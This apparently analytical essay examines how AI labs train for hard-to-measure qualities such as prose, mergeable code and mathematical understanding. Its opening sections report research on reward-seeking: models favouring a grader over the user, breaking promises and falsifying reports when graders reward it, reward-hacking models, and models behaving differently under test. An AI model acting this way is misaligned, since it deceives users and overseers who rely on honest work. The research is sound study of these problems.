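A model can learn a lot about a judge from scores alone. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to improve a prompt for writing poems. A judge model scored the poems against a rubric the agents could not see.

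In one run, Claude Fable 5 tried to improve a prompt for writing poems, which were scored on a rubric modelled on John Milton's poetry. It first compared styles and found that free verse scored 3.0 and high Romantic verse 4.1. It then looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, added them to the prompt and tested what happened without them. With fewer than 500 scored poems, it closed 91% of the gap in scores between a prompt written without guidance and one written with the rubric in view.

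The agent was told to learn the rubric, so the result is not evidence of cheating. But it does show how few scores an agent needs to learn what a judge rewards, including any features that have little to do with good poetry. Reinforcement learning supplies far more scores than that. One pass through Gunjal and colleagues' 20,000 medical prompts, with 16 answers to each, would yield 320,000.

Models can also apply this habit to more than one judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

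Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its user behave identically whenever the grader and user agree. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while developers preferred ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy used list comprehensions than the second. If the first used them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour.

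They applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less.

Tests of honesty showed the same pattern. In one, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to avoid bad consequences, gave a similar result.

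To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues used a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its rewards. That model's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Because an ordinary model can also have a sizeable gap, the growth during training is more informative than the gap at any one moment. The o3 versions were not finished products, so the experiment does not show how strongly released models seek reward.

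A reward-seeking model trained with a judge of prose may learn to write for the judge rather than the reader, as Mowshowitz suspected of GPT-6.2. A later test might not reveal this, because the model might also write for whatever grader it expects the test to use.

### Code that passes its tests but cannot be merged

An open-source maintainer's decision whether to merge a proposed change into a project's code is a practical test of a quality that programs cannot fully check. Maintainers consider readability, documentation and fit with the project as well as whether the code works.

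For METR's *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none of them ready to merge:

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
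| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests included | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the main function, the changes that passed had roughly the same problems as those that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change ready to merge, about a third of the time people had taken to do the original tasks. Only four changes passed, so these comparisons are rough.

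A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), recruited four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. Standards may have shifted since the projects merged those 47 changes, but some of the rejections probably reflect disagreement between competent reviewers.

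METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. The adjusted rate was still about 24 percentage points below the rate at which the models passed the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed would not have been merged. The 68% comes from a sample of 47, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Even if it were 55%, METR's published averages imply that the gap would be about 16 points.

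GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. METR tested only single attempts without feedback, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The differences between models and the possible gains from prompting both suggest that code can become cleaner without becoming less correct.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from the coding company Cognition, describes a different test for the newest models, a benchmark that measures whether a maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks and wrote down their standards as criteria. Programs run the tests, check whether a change touches files it should leave alone, and confirm that the model's own tests fail on the old, faulty code. A judge model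 assesses readability and design.

Some of the criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any blocker scores zero. This avoids the weakness of the bug-fix rubric, where an explanation that gave the wrong cause still earned 0.66. Each author also had to try to cheat the rubric with a bad solution, and then write an unusual but valid solution to check that the rubric accepted it.

One task shows how such a rubric can deal with a quality whose effects appear only later. The model had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long warning through it and printed the rest directly. The program's output is the same either way, so an ordinary output test would not catch the difference. But if somebody later changes the function, the first line could be separated from the rest of the warning. The maintainer foresaw this and made sending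 the whole warning through the function a blocker.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and added 43% more blockers per task. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs and not only where the user noticed it. Scores fell, especially for weaker models:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
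| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November 2026, and that testers found it communicated more clearly than earlier Fable models. So here too, code and prose seem to have improved together.

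A score of 49.1% doesn't mean maintainers would merge 49.1% of the changes. A change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so at least 49.1% of the changes cleared them all. FrontierCode also relies on criteria maintainers wrote in advance, whereas in METR's study, maintainers read each change. The two studies used different tasks and models, so comparing their results doesn't show how much AI code has improved. Asking maintainers to review a sample of FrontierCode solutions blind would show how well the rubrics predict their decisions.

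### Five choices for a lab

Rewarding the quality through a judge model has the most direct effect on what the trained model does by default. This option is most attractive when experts largely agree and the lab has the resources to compare the judge's scores with theirs, as with maintainable code. The main drawback is the expert time required. If each rubric took 40 hours, as each FrontierCode task did, writing rubrics for 20,000 training prompts would take 800,000 hours. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics did about as well as human ones, which makes this option practical, at least in medicine. The lab also has to keep retraining or replacing the judge as training exposes the judge's weaknesses.

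Using the judge only as a release check keeps it out of the reward, so training doesn't directly reward the model for exploiting it. Choosing among a few finished models also puts much less optimisation pressure on a metric than thousands of training steps do. A release check therefore suits a judge that can detect a large decline in prose quality but is too easy to game to use in training. The check can reject a bad model but can't improve its writing. A reward-seeking model may also behave unusually well during the test.

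People who review samples can notice faults that no rubric lists. They can also reveal when training has begun to exploit a judge. Suppose the judge approves 80% of answers before training and 95% afterwards, while people approve 70% both times. The judge's score has risen without any benefit to readers. For prose, the lab can also record which readers prefer which style instead of averaging their preferences. Reviews are slow and expensive, though, and people can be misled too, as when users' ratings of GPT-4o's answers helped to make the model sycophantic.

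If a second model revises the work in a separate step, the lab can train the first mainly for correctness. This suits code especially well, because the lab can rerun the tests after the second model has tidied the program and discard any revision that fails. A second pass could also fix many of the faults that METR found, such as missing tests and documentation. For prose, it isn't enough to check that the final answer is unchanged, because a rewrite can introduce errors elsewhere. The extra step also takes time and computing power on every task.

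A lab can reasonably leave a quality unoptimised when every available judge is likely to do more harm than good. That may be true of fruitfulness, because a reward would favour ideas that look promising to today's judges and could discourage odd ones that would have proved fruitful later. A lab may also have reason to leave a model's private reasoning alone, because Kirchner and colleagues warn that training it to be readable could make the model less accurate and teach it to hide its intentions. The lab then has to accept that the reasoning may become harder to read, as the solutions did in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment when the model was rewarded only for correct answers.

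## Should AI labs aim for understanding as well as proofs in mathematics?

AI labs should aim for understanding when mathematicians will want to build on a result, and can settle for a checked proof when all that matters is whether the result is true. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers on open problems, and specialists found most of them very hard to read. This was probably mostly because too little effort went into explanation and there was no good way to measure its quality. The two aims also conflict, but that has more to do with mathematicians' time and credit than with what a model can do.

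### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each proof, and if the kernel accepts it, the theorem is true exactly as written in the code.

A theorem stated in Lean may not be the one its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version. But an AI system could make the same mistake and then produce a valid proof that appears to show Fermat was wrong, as Klowden and Tao (2026) warn in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*.

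Some statements are much easier to check than others. One of OpenAI's October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the Lean statement of this result takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. By contrast, Xena reports that a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main library lacks.

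The startup Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The theorem's original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formalised theorem means, and Xena reported no known case of anyone carefully checking all of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Lean accepts the proof. If a definition described the wrong group, the list of groups would probably be incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof would exist.

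The kernel can also contain bugs, and AI agents have become good at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has its own formal proof of consistency, and mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its developer reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). For most Lean proofs, then, a mismatch between the code and the intended theorem is a more serious worry than a faulty kernel.

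### Explicit and implicit goals

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. In a keynote at Stanford in spring 2026, he argued for valuing more than valid proofs. The full text of the keynote, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, circulates only as an anonymous transcript, but The Stanford Daily reported its main points in *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026), and Tao had published several of them in March.

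The explicit goal of a project is the one people announce, such as proving a conjecture. Mathematicians also want to know which idea overcame which difficulty, how the proof relates to earlier work and what to ask next, and they want the people involved to become better at solving problems. Tao calls these goals implicit. Nobody had to state them, because anyone who spent months finding a proof achieved many of them along the way. But AI can now achieve the explicit goal without achieving the implicit ones.

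One of Tao's examples is a correct ten-page proof, found with GPT, of a problem from a website that collects Paul Erdős's open questions. One of its key lemmas is Mertens's theorem, a classic result that a human author would have just cited. The lemma isn't labelled as the theorem, so a reader may mistake it for one of the proof's main new ideas.

A finished proof was thus a good proxy for understanding as long as people wrote the proofs. Klowden and Tao say that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", which includes a sense of why it works and which parts are new. A model trained only for formal correctness could write "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach much less than expected.

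Tao makes the same distinction for Lean code. "Merely true" formalisation aims only to confirm that a theorem holds, so ugly code does no harm. In multi-objective formalisation, the code should also be readable, reusable and compatible with other people's work. In the spring, he thought AI was already suitable for merely true formalisation, but that multi-objective formalisation still needed people to direct the work and give AI only small, well-defined tasks. He attributed this partly to AI having been trained mostly to produce code that compiles.

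### Proof digestion

Tao divides solving a problem into three stages. Generation finds a proof, verification confirms that it has no errors, and digestion extracts the main ideas, connects them to other work and explains how somebody might have thought of them. All three used to be hard, so people who had spent months finding a proof had usually done much of the verification and digestion too. AI has made generation and verification much faster, but Tao said that digestion had "not budged".

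Verification has sped up further since he spoke. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

Mathematicians can understand more even as the backlog of undigested results grows. Suppose the specialists in one field can digest ten results a year, and AI raises the number of new results from 12 to 120. The backlog then grows by 110 a year instead of two, but the specialists can choose the ten most valuable results out of 120, so they may learn more than before. AI does harm if it leads them to digest fewer results. Suppose people used to digest eight of the ten by proving them. If AI takes over the proving and nobody takes over the digesting, the field will digest only two results a year, however many AI proves.

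Tao expects that people will often not take over the work of making an AI's proof clear, because of what he calls the incentive gap. Mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. If an AI system proves a famous theorem with a million lines of tangled code, the theorem is settled, and far fewer people will volunteer to write a clear version. So progress on the explicit goal of proving theorems can set back implicit goals such as understanding. In the economists' example, a worker paid for only one of two tasks neglects the unmeasured one. Here, the first proof also removes the reward that would have led someone else to do both tasks.

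The evidence for the incentive gap is mixed. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres, which a team of mathematicians was already formalising. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team carried on with its own version of the eight-dimensional result. Kevin Buzzard also said he would continue formalising a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem even though Anthropic had finished first. But both projects were already under way, so they don't show how many people would start one after AI had settled the question.

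The Erdős website is an example of this gap. Its list of AI contributions awaiting assessment had grown from one or two entries to about 20 by the time Tao spoke. He described a typical message, whose author had used GPT to obtain a result, had no time to verify every detail and hoped that others would check it. The author had already claimed the credit, so they left the remaining work to others.

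Tao returned to the subject in a July talk, reported in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He said that after a proof has been explained, other mathematicians have to accept it and want to use it, and the best results end up in textbooks. Engineers and physicists learn their mathematics from textbooks, not from the latest papers. He also credited centuries of this digestion for much of AI's success in mathematics, which gives AI labs their own reason to care about it.

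### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. The medallists object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, though they accept that AI can solve major problems and could improve the study of mathematics.

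The medallists write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. When companies rush to announce solutions, nobody has time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. Ideas conceived by AI also depend on mathematicians who are willing to develop them and pass them on, and the medallists worry that this could stop happening. More than 7,000 people had signed by 16 September.

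The medallists claim, in the terms used for over-optimisation, that the proxy no longer tracks the objective and that optimising the proxy further may do damage. They have good evidence for the first claim. For the second, they offer a plausible mechanism but no measurements, and any damage would take years to show.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, less than four weeks later, OpenAI released 722 papers with results on 372 open problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About a fifth of the results were counterexamples, and the rest were mostly general proofs.

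By Xena's count, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but some of the code covers only part of the paper. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. Excluding those 38 leaves about 252 theorems, or 35% of the number of papers, which is close to Quanta Magazine's estimate that about a third of the results came with formal proofs.

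OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and repaired 14 others. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is only weak evidence in favour of formal checking, because the same error led to all three withdrawals.

The complaints about exposition were harsher than those about errors. Avigad and colleagues, who include some of the leading experts on Lean, thought the release contained "astonishing and important mathematics" but called most of the write-ups "impenetrable". They also found that many papers differed from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known. She writes that the papers are "all easy rejects" by that standard. She adds that some ChatGPT users had already found some of the results and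 were writing them up properly when OpenAI published first. If so, OpenAI took credit from people who would have explained the results.

OpenAI had anticipated some of this. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI published with the papers, says the company had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI also promises better citations and exposition in future releases, and money for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. It published summaries of the model's reasoning, but only for ten results. According to The Stanford Daily, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had told the Stanford meeting in the spring that people might soon outsource thinking but could not outsource understanding: "You have to do the understanding for yourself." Readers do have to do that work themselves, but a clear paper makes it much easier.

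### Objections to the declaration

*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) agrees with much of the declaration. Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, recalls trying as a boy to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by taking differences between successive cubes. He failed, but he later understood difference sequences much better because he had discovered them himself. He disagrees with the declaration about the ranking of goals. Some mathematicians want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others want understanding and value problems as a means. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he does not want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free early access to models but has never paid him.

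If Gowers is right, no single weight on understanding would suit every mathematician. But papers should still be understandable, because even a mathematician who mainly wants to solve problems needs to extract a method from a proof before using it on the next problem.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in one of the replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that understanding is relative and selective. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully absorbed, and nobody has absorbed the whole classification of finite simple groups. On this view, a formally verified machine proof would be one more reliable tool. Nguyen also compares the loss of prestige to what happened in navigation, where people now use GPS to find a ship's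 longitude, once a great scientific challenge.

OpenAI's release offers some support for Nguyen. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the release cite its result on the zeta function. An author can rely on such a theorem without knowing how the proof works, but this is safe only if the proof has been verified. The same release extends a famous negative answer about equations from whole numbers to fractions. That proof relies on two other new papers, and nobody had confirmed either of them by 10 October. Nguyen's argument also applies only when mathematicians use a theorem's statement. They often get more from the method, which they can adapt to problems the theorem doesn't cover, but somebody has to understand the proof to do that.

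Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, wrote the other reply. Doğan accepts that mathematics is about understanding, but asks why its institutions have spent decades rewarding something else. Departments count papers and citations, and postdocs' careers depend on their publication lists. Doğan argues that it would be strange to build such a system "and then blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient" at producing what it rewards. Doğan thinks the 25 medallists missed a chance to push universities and journals to change how they give credit. This objection is hard to answer, because the labs did not invent the proxy they are optimising. It also suggests that even if their models wrote well, labs could not close the incentive gap alone.

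Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis formulated an important conjecture about quantum computing in 2009, and in autumn 2026 a startup announced a proof by AI. Aaronson expressed mixed feelings, according to Quanta Magazine.

### Can human feedback train a model to digest proofs?

Tao was asked at Stanford whether reinforcement learning with human feedback could teach models to digest proofs. His short answer was no, for two reasons. A lab could write a rubric that checks whether a paper cites its sources and highlights the right steps, but training on it too heavily would produce papers that look like explanations and mislead the reader about what matters. Digestion also takes time, because a paper's importance may become clear only years later. Klowden and Tao add that published papers record successful proofs and rarely the failed attempts behind them, so there is little to learn from.

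The experiments with judge models support the first reason, since models learned to write convincing wrong solutions when they were rewarded only for a judge's approval. Lean would catch errors in a proof but not in the explanation of it. A paper could prove a true result but misidentify the step that made it possible, and readers who trusted the paper would misunderstand why the proof works.

But some parts of digestion are easier to assess. Whether a lemma is Mertens's theorem is a question of fact that a specialist can settle in minutes. A rubric that penalises leaving standard results unnamed would address the fault in Tao's own example, and a model would struggle to satisfy it without naming those results. Lean can also check a few claims within an explanation, such as whether the proof still works without a certain assumption.

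The second reason is strong for fruitfulness but weak for clarity, because clarity can be tested in days or weeks rather than years. Tao proposes checking whether somebody can give a talk about the proof and answer questions from the audience. A lab could run that test on a few dozen papers and use the results to check a cheaper judge, as with expert reviews of code.

The shortage of data is less serious for the labs than for everyone else because they can record every failed attempt their models make. Few mathematicians have recorded their own. The labs' records would show which approaches failed and where, though they might not explain how a person would find the proof.

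Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests another measure in Sanderson (2026), *If math is more than proof*. He wants mathematicians to give academic credit for "motivated explanations", which explain how anyone would think of an idea. Proofs start with definitions, but a motivated explanation must show the reader a problem before introducing the definition that solves it, and can start from a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. Sanderson concedes that no software will ever check these explanations the way Lean checks proofs. But readers can ask whether the origin of each new idea is clear, and he finds the answers close enough to yes or no for practical use.

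That would make a better rubric than a general request for clarity, because the judge would know what to look for. Tao's objection would still apply. A model could invent a plausible story of discovery for every definition, and Sanderson's standard allows some fiction. A false history does little harm if the reader gets the right idea, so a lab would have to test what readers can do afterwards.

Tao's work suggests a way to do this with few resources. He helps to run a contest in which people write a one-page cheat sheet to help a weak AI model judge whether one law of algebra implies another. Such models are right about 55% of the time without help, barely better than guessing, and 80% to 90% of the time with the best cheat sheets. In the next round, the models must also supply Lean proofs or disproofs.

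A lab could score explanations in the same way. It would give a weaker model an explanation of one proof, set it related problems and use Lean to check its answers. An explanation that only looked helpful would score badly because it wouldn't improve the weaker model's answers. This goes beyond the legibility experiments, which tested only whether a weaker model could tell right solutions from wrong ones. But a list of tricks might help the weaker model more than an account of why the proof works, so the lab would still need to check the scores against human readers.

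### Neglect, a missing metric or a conflict?

The problems with OpenAI's papers look partly like neglect. Xena's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. Even at the higher figure, the computing for all 372 results would have cost $372,000, and OpenAI could easily have afforded to spend as much again on improving the explanations. Specialists' time is a greater constraint, since one week of an expert's attention per result would add up to about seven years of work.

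More computing power alone may not achieve much, however. Tao says that asking another AI system to improve a proof's exposition "helps a little", and that better prompts can fix some of the defects. The sphere-packing team found that cleaning up AI-written Lean code was more trouble than it was worth, and did better by starting again, still with ample help from AI. Rewriting a Lean proof at least can't make it incorrect without anyone noticing, because the kernel checks the new version. Rewritten prose has no such check, and Kim and Lee did not test their translator's rewritten solutions on human readers.

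These modest gains suggest that a metric for the quality of explanations is missing. Training a model on correctness doesn't teach it what makes one explanation better than another. Huiberts describes the papers as "exhaust fumes" from OpenAI's internal benchmarking, and a benchmark that counts solved problems gives no credit for a readable solution. A missing metric is harder to confirm than neglect, because outsiders can see the papers but not the reward used in training.

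There is less evidence that finding proofs and explaining them conflict within a model. Avigad and colleagues single out two lab results as done well: OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the density of the zeta function's zeros. Both contributed to understanding, and other mathematicians later built on them. AI can therefore help produce mathematics that is new, correct and useful to others. But these were individual results, and a lab can give one result much more attention than it can give each of 372.

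The two objectives conflict more clearly in how a lab publishes results than in the model itself. When a lab releases hundreds of results at once, the few specialists who can digest them must divide their attention. The order of publication also matters more in mathematics than in code. A lab whose model writes messy programs can release a tidier version next month and lose little, but once it publishes an impenetrable proof of a famous conjecture, it has taken the credit for being first, and nobody who writes a clearer proof later can earn that credit.

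Understanding can sometimes come after the proof. The first proof of Szemerédi's theorem, which is about patterns in sets of whole numbers, was complicated and opaque, but mathematicians later celebrated more illuminating ones. Tao agrees that this can happen with AI proofs too, because knowing that a theorem is true can inspire people to find another proof. He worries, however, that AI may prove a hundred such theorems at once, with only one or two people able to find a more illuminating proof of each.

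Some results don't need an explanation. Tao mentions the branch of number theory that works out exact constants, where one improved bound should update many others, much as changing one cell updates a spreadsheet. He also led a project that settled 22 million questions about which laws of algebra imply which others, far too many for anyone to want an explanation of each. For results like these, a lab can publish only the Lean proofs. For a famous conjecture, it should pay for an explanation before it publishes, while the specialists who could write one can still share the credit for the result.

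## Should one model and one team pursue both objectives?

One model should usually pursue both objectives when a single task requires both, such as fixing a bug and explaining the fix. When the objectives belong to different kinds of work, a lab can train a separate model for each and often combine the models afterwards. Each objective probably needs its own team, with one person in charge of the trade-offs between the objectives.

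### Can anyone maximise two things?

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that it is "logically impossible" to maximise two different things at once (quoted in Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009, *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*). He made an exception for measures that always rank the options in the same order, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do with temperatures. Jensen wanted firms to have a single overall goal, and wrote that a manager told to maximise current profit, market share and future growth has "no way to make a reasoned decision".

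The earlier models A (80 on coding, 60 on writing) and B (70 on both) show what Jensen meant. A team told to maximise both coding and writing has no reason to prefer either model unless the lab adds a rule for choosing between them. A weight of 0.7 on coding selects A, a minimum of 65 for writing selects B, and strict priority for coding selects A. Jensen could answer that a weighted sum is a single objective with two parts, and he would be right. His argument therefore counts against leaving the exchange rate unstated, but a lab can still care about both skills.

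Many firms leave it unstated. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite Marshall Meyer's 2002 observation that companies commonly have fifty to sixty top-level performance measures.

### A simulation of too many goals

Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated such a firm. It makes 24 decisions, each with two options. Every option contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to each goal, and the firm's performance on a goal is the average of the 24 contributions. In each period the firm tries changing one decision. Its managers cannot combine the goals into a single score, so they keep the change only if it raises performance on at least one goal and lowers it on none.

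A firm that starts with random decisions scores about 0.5. After 250 periods, a firm with one goal reached about 0.66, a firm with two goals reached about 0.58, and a firm with eight goals had not improved.

Simple arithmetic reproduces these results when the decisions do not affect one another. With one goal, the firm ends up with the better of two random options on every decision, which is worth 2/3 on average. With two goals, the same option is better on both only half the time. In the other half, any change would harm one goal, so the firm keeps whatever it started with, worth 1/2 on average. The overall average is 7/12, or 0.58. With *G* goals, one option is better on all of them with probability 1/2^(*G* − 1), so

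average performance = 1/2 + (1/6) × 1/2^(*G* − 1)

We can also work out what happens if the firm pursues one goal and ignores the rest, or adds up all the goals with equal weights. The table gives the average over all the goals:

| Goals | No goal may get worse | Pursue one goal only | Add up all the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
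| 8 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The last column falls because the goals conflict, and few options are best for all of them. The gap between the last column and the first is how much a firm loses by refusing to give up anything on one goal for a gain on another. With eight goals, even a firm that ignores seven of them does better on average than one that tries to protect them all.

Ethiraj and Levinthal accept that the problem becomes trivial if managers can add their goals into one score. They assume managers can't, and cite research in psychology and economics on how badly people combine unlike outcomes. A training algorithm doesn't have this problem, because its reward is already a single number. The simulation is more relevant to the people who decide what to release. If a lab tracks fifty metrics and rejects any model that is worse on even one, it will reject almost every improvement. Allowing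 each guardrail metric to drop by a set margin, as Spotify does, makes the rule less strict.

Ethiraj and Levinthal also tested three remedies in firms whose decisions do affect one another. The firm could pursue one goal throughout, switch goals periodically, or give each of its four departments different goals. All three beat pursuing every goal at once. They did about equally well with four goals, but with eight, dividing them among departments worked best.

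The best remedy also depended on how the goals were related. Pursuing a single goal was best when the goals tended to rise together, because progress on one brought progress on the others. When the goals tended to conflict, switching between them was better than pursuing only one. Ethiraj and Levinthal's real example of switching is Komatsu, a Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment, which concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, on costs from 1965 to 1970 and then on expansion abroad. In the simulation, though, performance dropped sharply at each switch, as the firm lost some of its gains on the previous goal. Dividing the goals among departments worked less well when one department's decisions strongly affected the others.

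### Evidence from French manufacturers

Real firms show a milder version of the same problem. *What Do Multiple Objectives Really Mean for Performance?* (Obloj and Sengul, 2020) used data on French manufacturers' objectives and results. Firms tended to do better on a metric when they had made it an objective, and worse the more other objectives they pursued. This held for most objectives but not all.

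In *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, Sengul explains that a firm's results on two goals, such as efficiency and quality, move together more closely when it pursues them together than when it pursues them separately. Sengul suggests that pursuing both can help a firm discover changes that improve both, such as a new process that raises quality without reducing efficiency. A team that works only on coding has no reason to look for such changes.

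Firms with frequent face-to-face coordination or performance-based pay coped better with many goals, and those that relied on information technology to coordinate coped worse. These firms chose their own goals and ways of working, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern. For example, a firm may add goals because it is already in trouble.

### Who should do which task?

The economic theory of job design gives a reason to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer who can split many small tasks between two workers. They conclude that the employer should assign each task to only one worker, and should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to the other, even if both are equally good at everything. The first worker then gets strong incentives, and the second gets weak ones.

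In the earlier example, the value of the work is √*x* + √*y* and only *x* is measured. One worker with ten units of effort and a bonus on *x* puts all ten into *x*, which produces a value of √10, or 3.16. Suppose instead that two workers have five units each. The first gets the bonus and puts all five into *x*. The second gets a fixed wage and willingly puts four into *y*. The value is then √5 + √4, or 4.24. Separating the tasks lets the employer reward *x* strongly without drawing effort away from *y*.

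*Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Firms narrow jobs because workers with broad ones work harder on whatever turns out to be well rewarded and neglect the rest. Firms have less need to do this when workers' own moral standards motivate them. Balmaceda finds that narrow jobs become less valuable as tasks become closer substitutes, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom find the opposite.

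Narrow jobs also have a drawback, because what people learn from one task often makes them better at another. For example, an engineer who reads users' complaints about confusing explanations may design a better coding tool.

Within a lab, this theory favours a separate team for prose, which managers should not judge by coding scores. It would also address the "limited bandwidth" that Altman blamed for GPT-5.2, if the lab hired people for it rather than moving them from coding. But if both teams are changing the same model, their work is very closely connected, because any update can affect every skill. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o in April 2025 had each looked beneficial when tested separately. So somebody has to test the teams' changes together and have the authority to decide how much coding ability the lab will give up for better prose.

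Sengul advises companies with both a commercial and a social purpose to integrate their work when one activity serves both purposes, and to use specialised units when the purposes need separate activities and different skills. This also suggests when a lab should use separate models. Explaining a bug fix requires accuracy and clarity in the same few sentences, which favours a single model. Writing a short story and optimising a database query have much less in common, so the case for separate models is stronger.

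### Training together or in stages

If a lab wants one model, the most direct method is joint training, in which each stage includes both kinds of task or rewards both qualities. The alternative is to train on one objective and then the other, but the second stage can undo part of the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Komatsu's approach is similar and has the same weakness.

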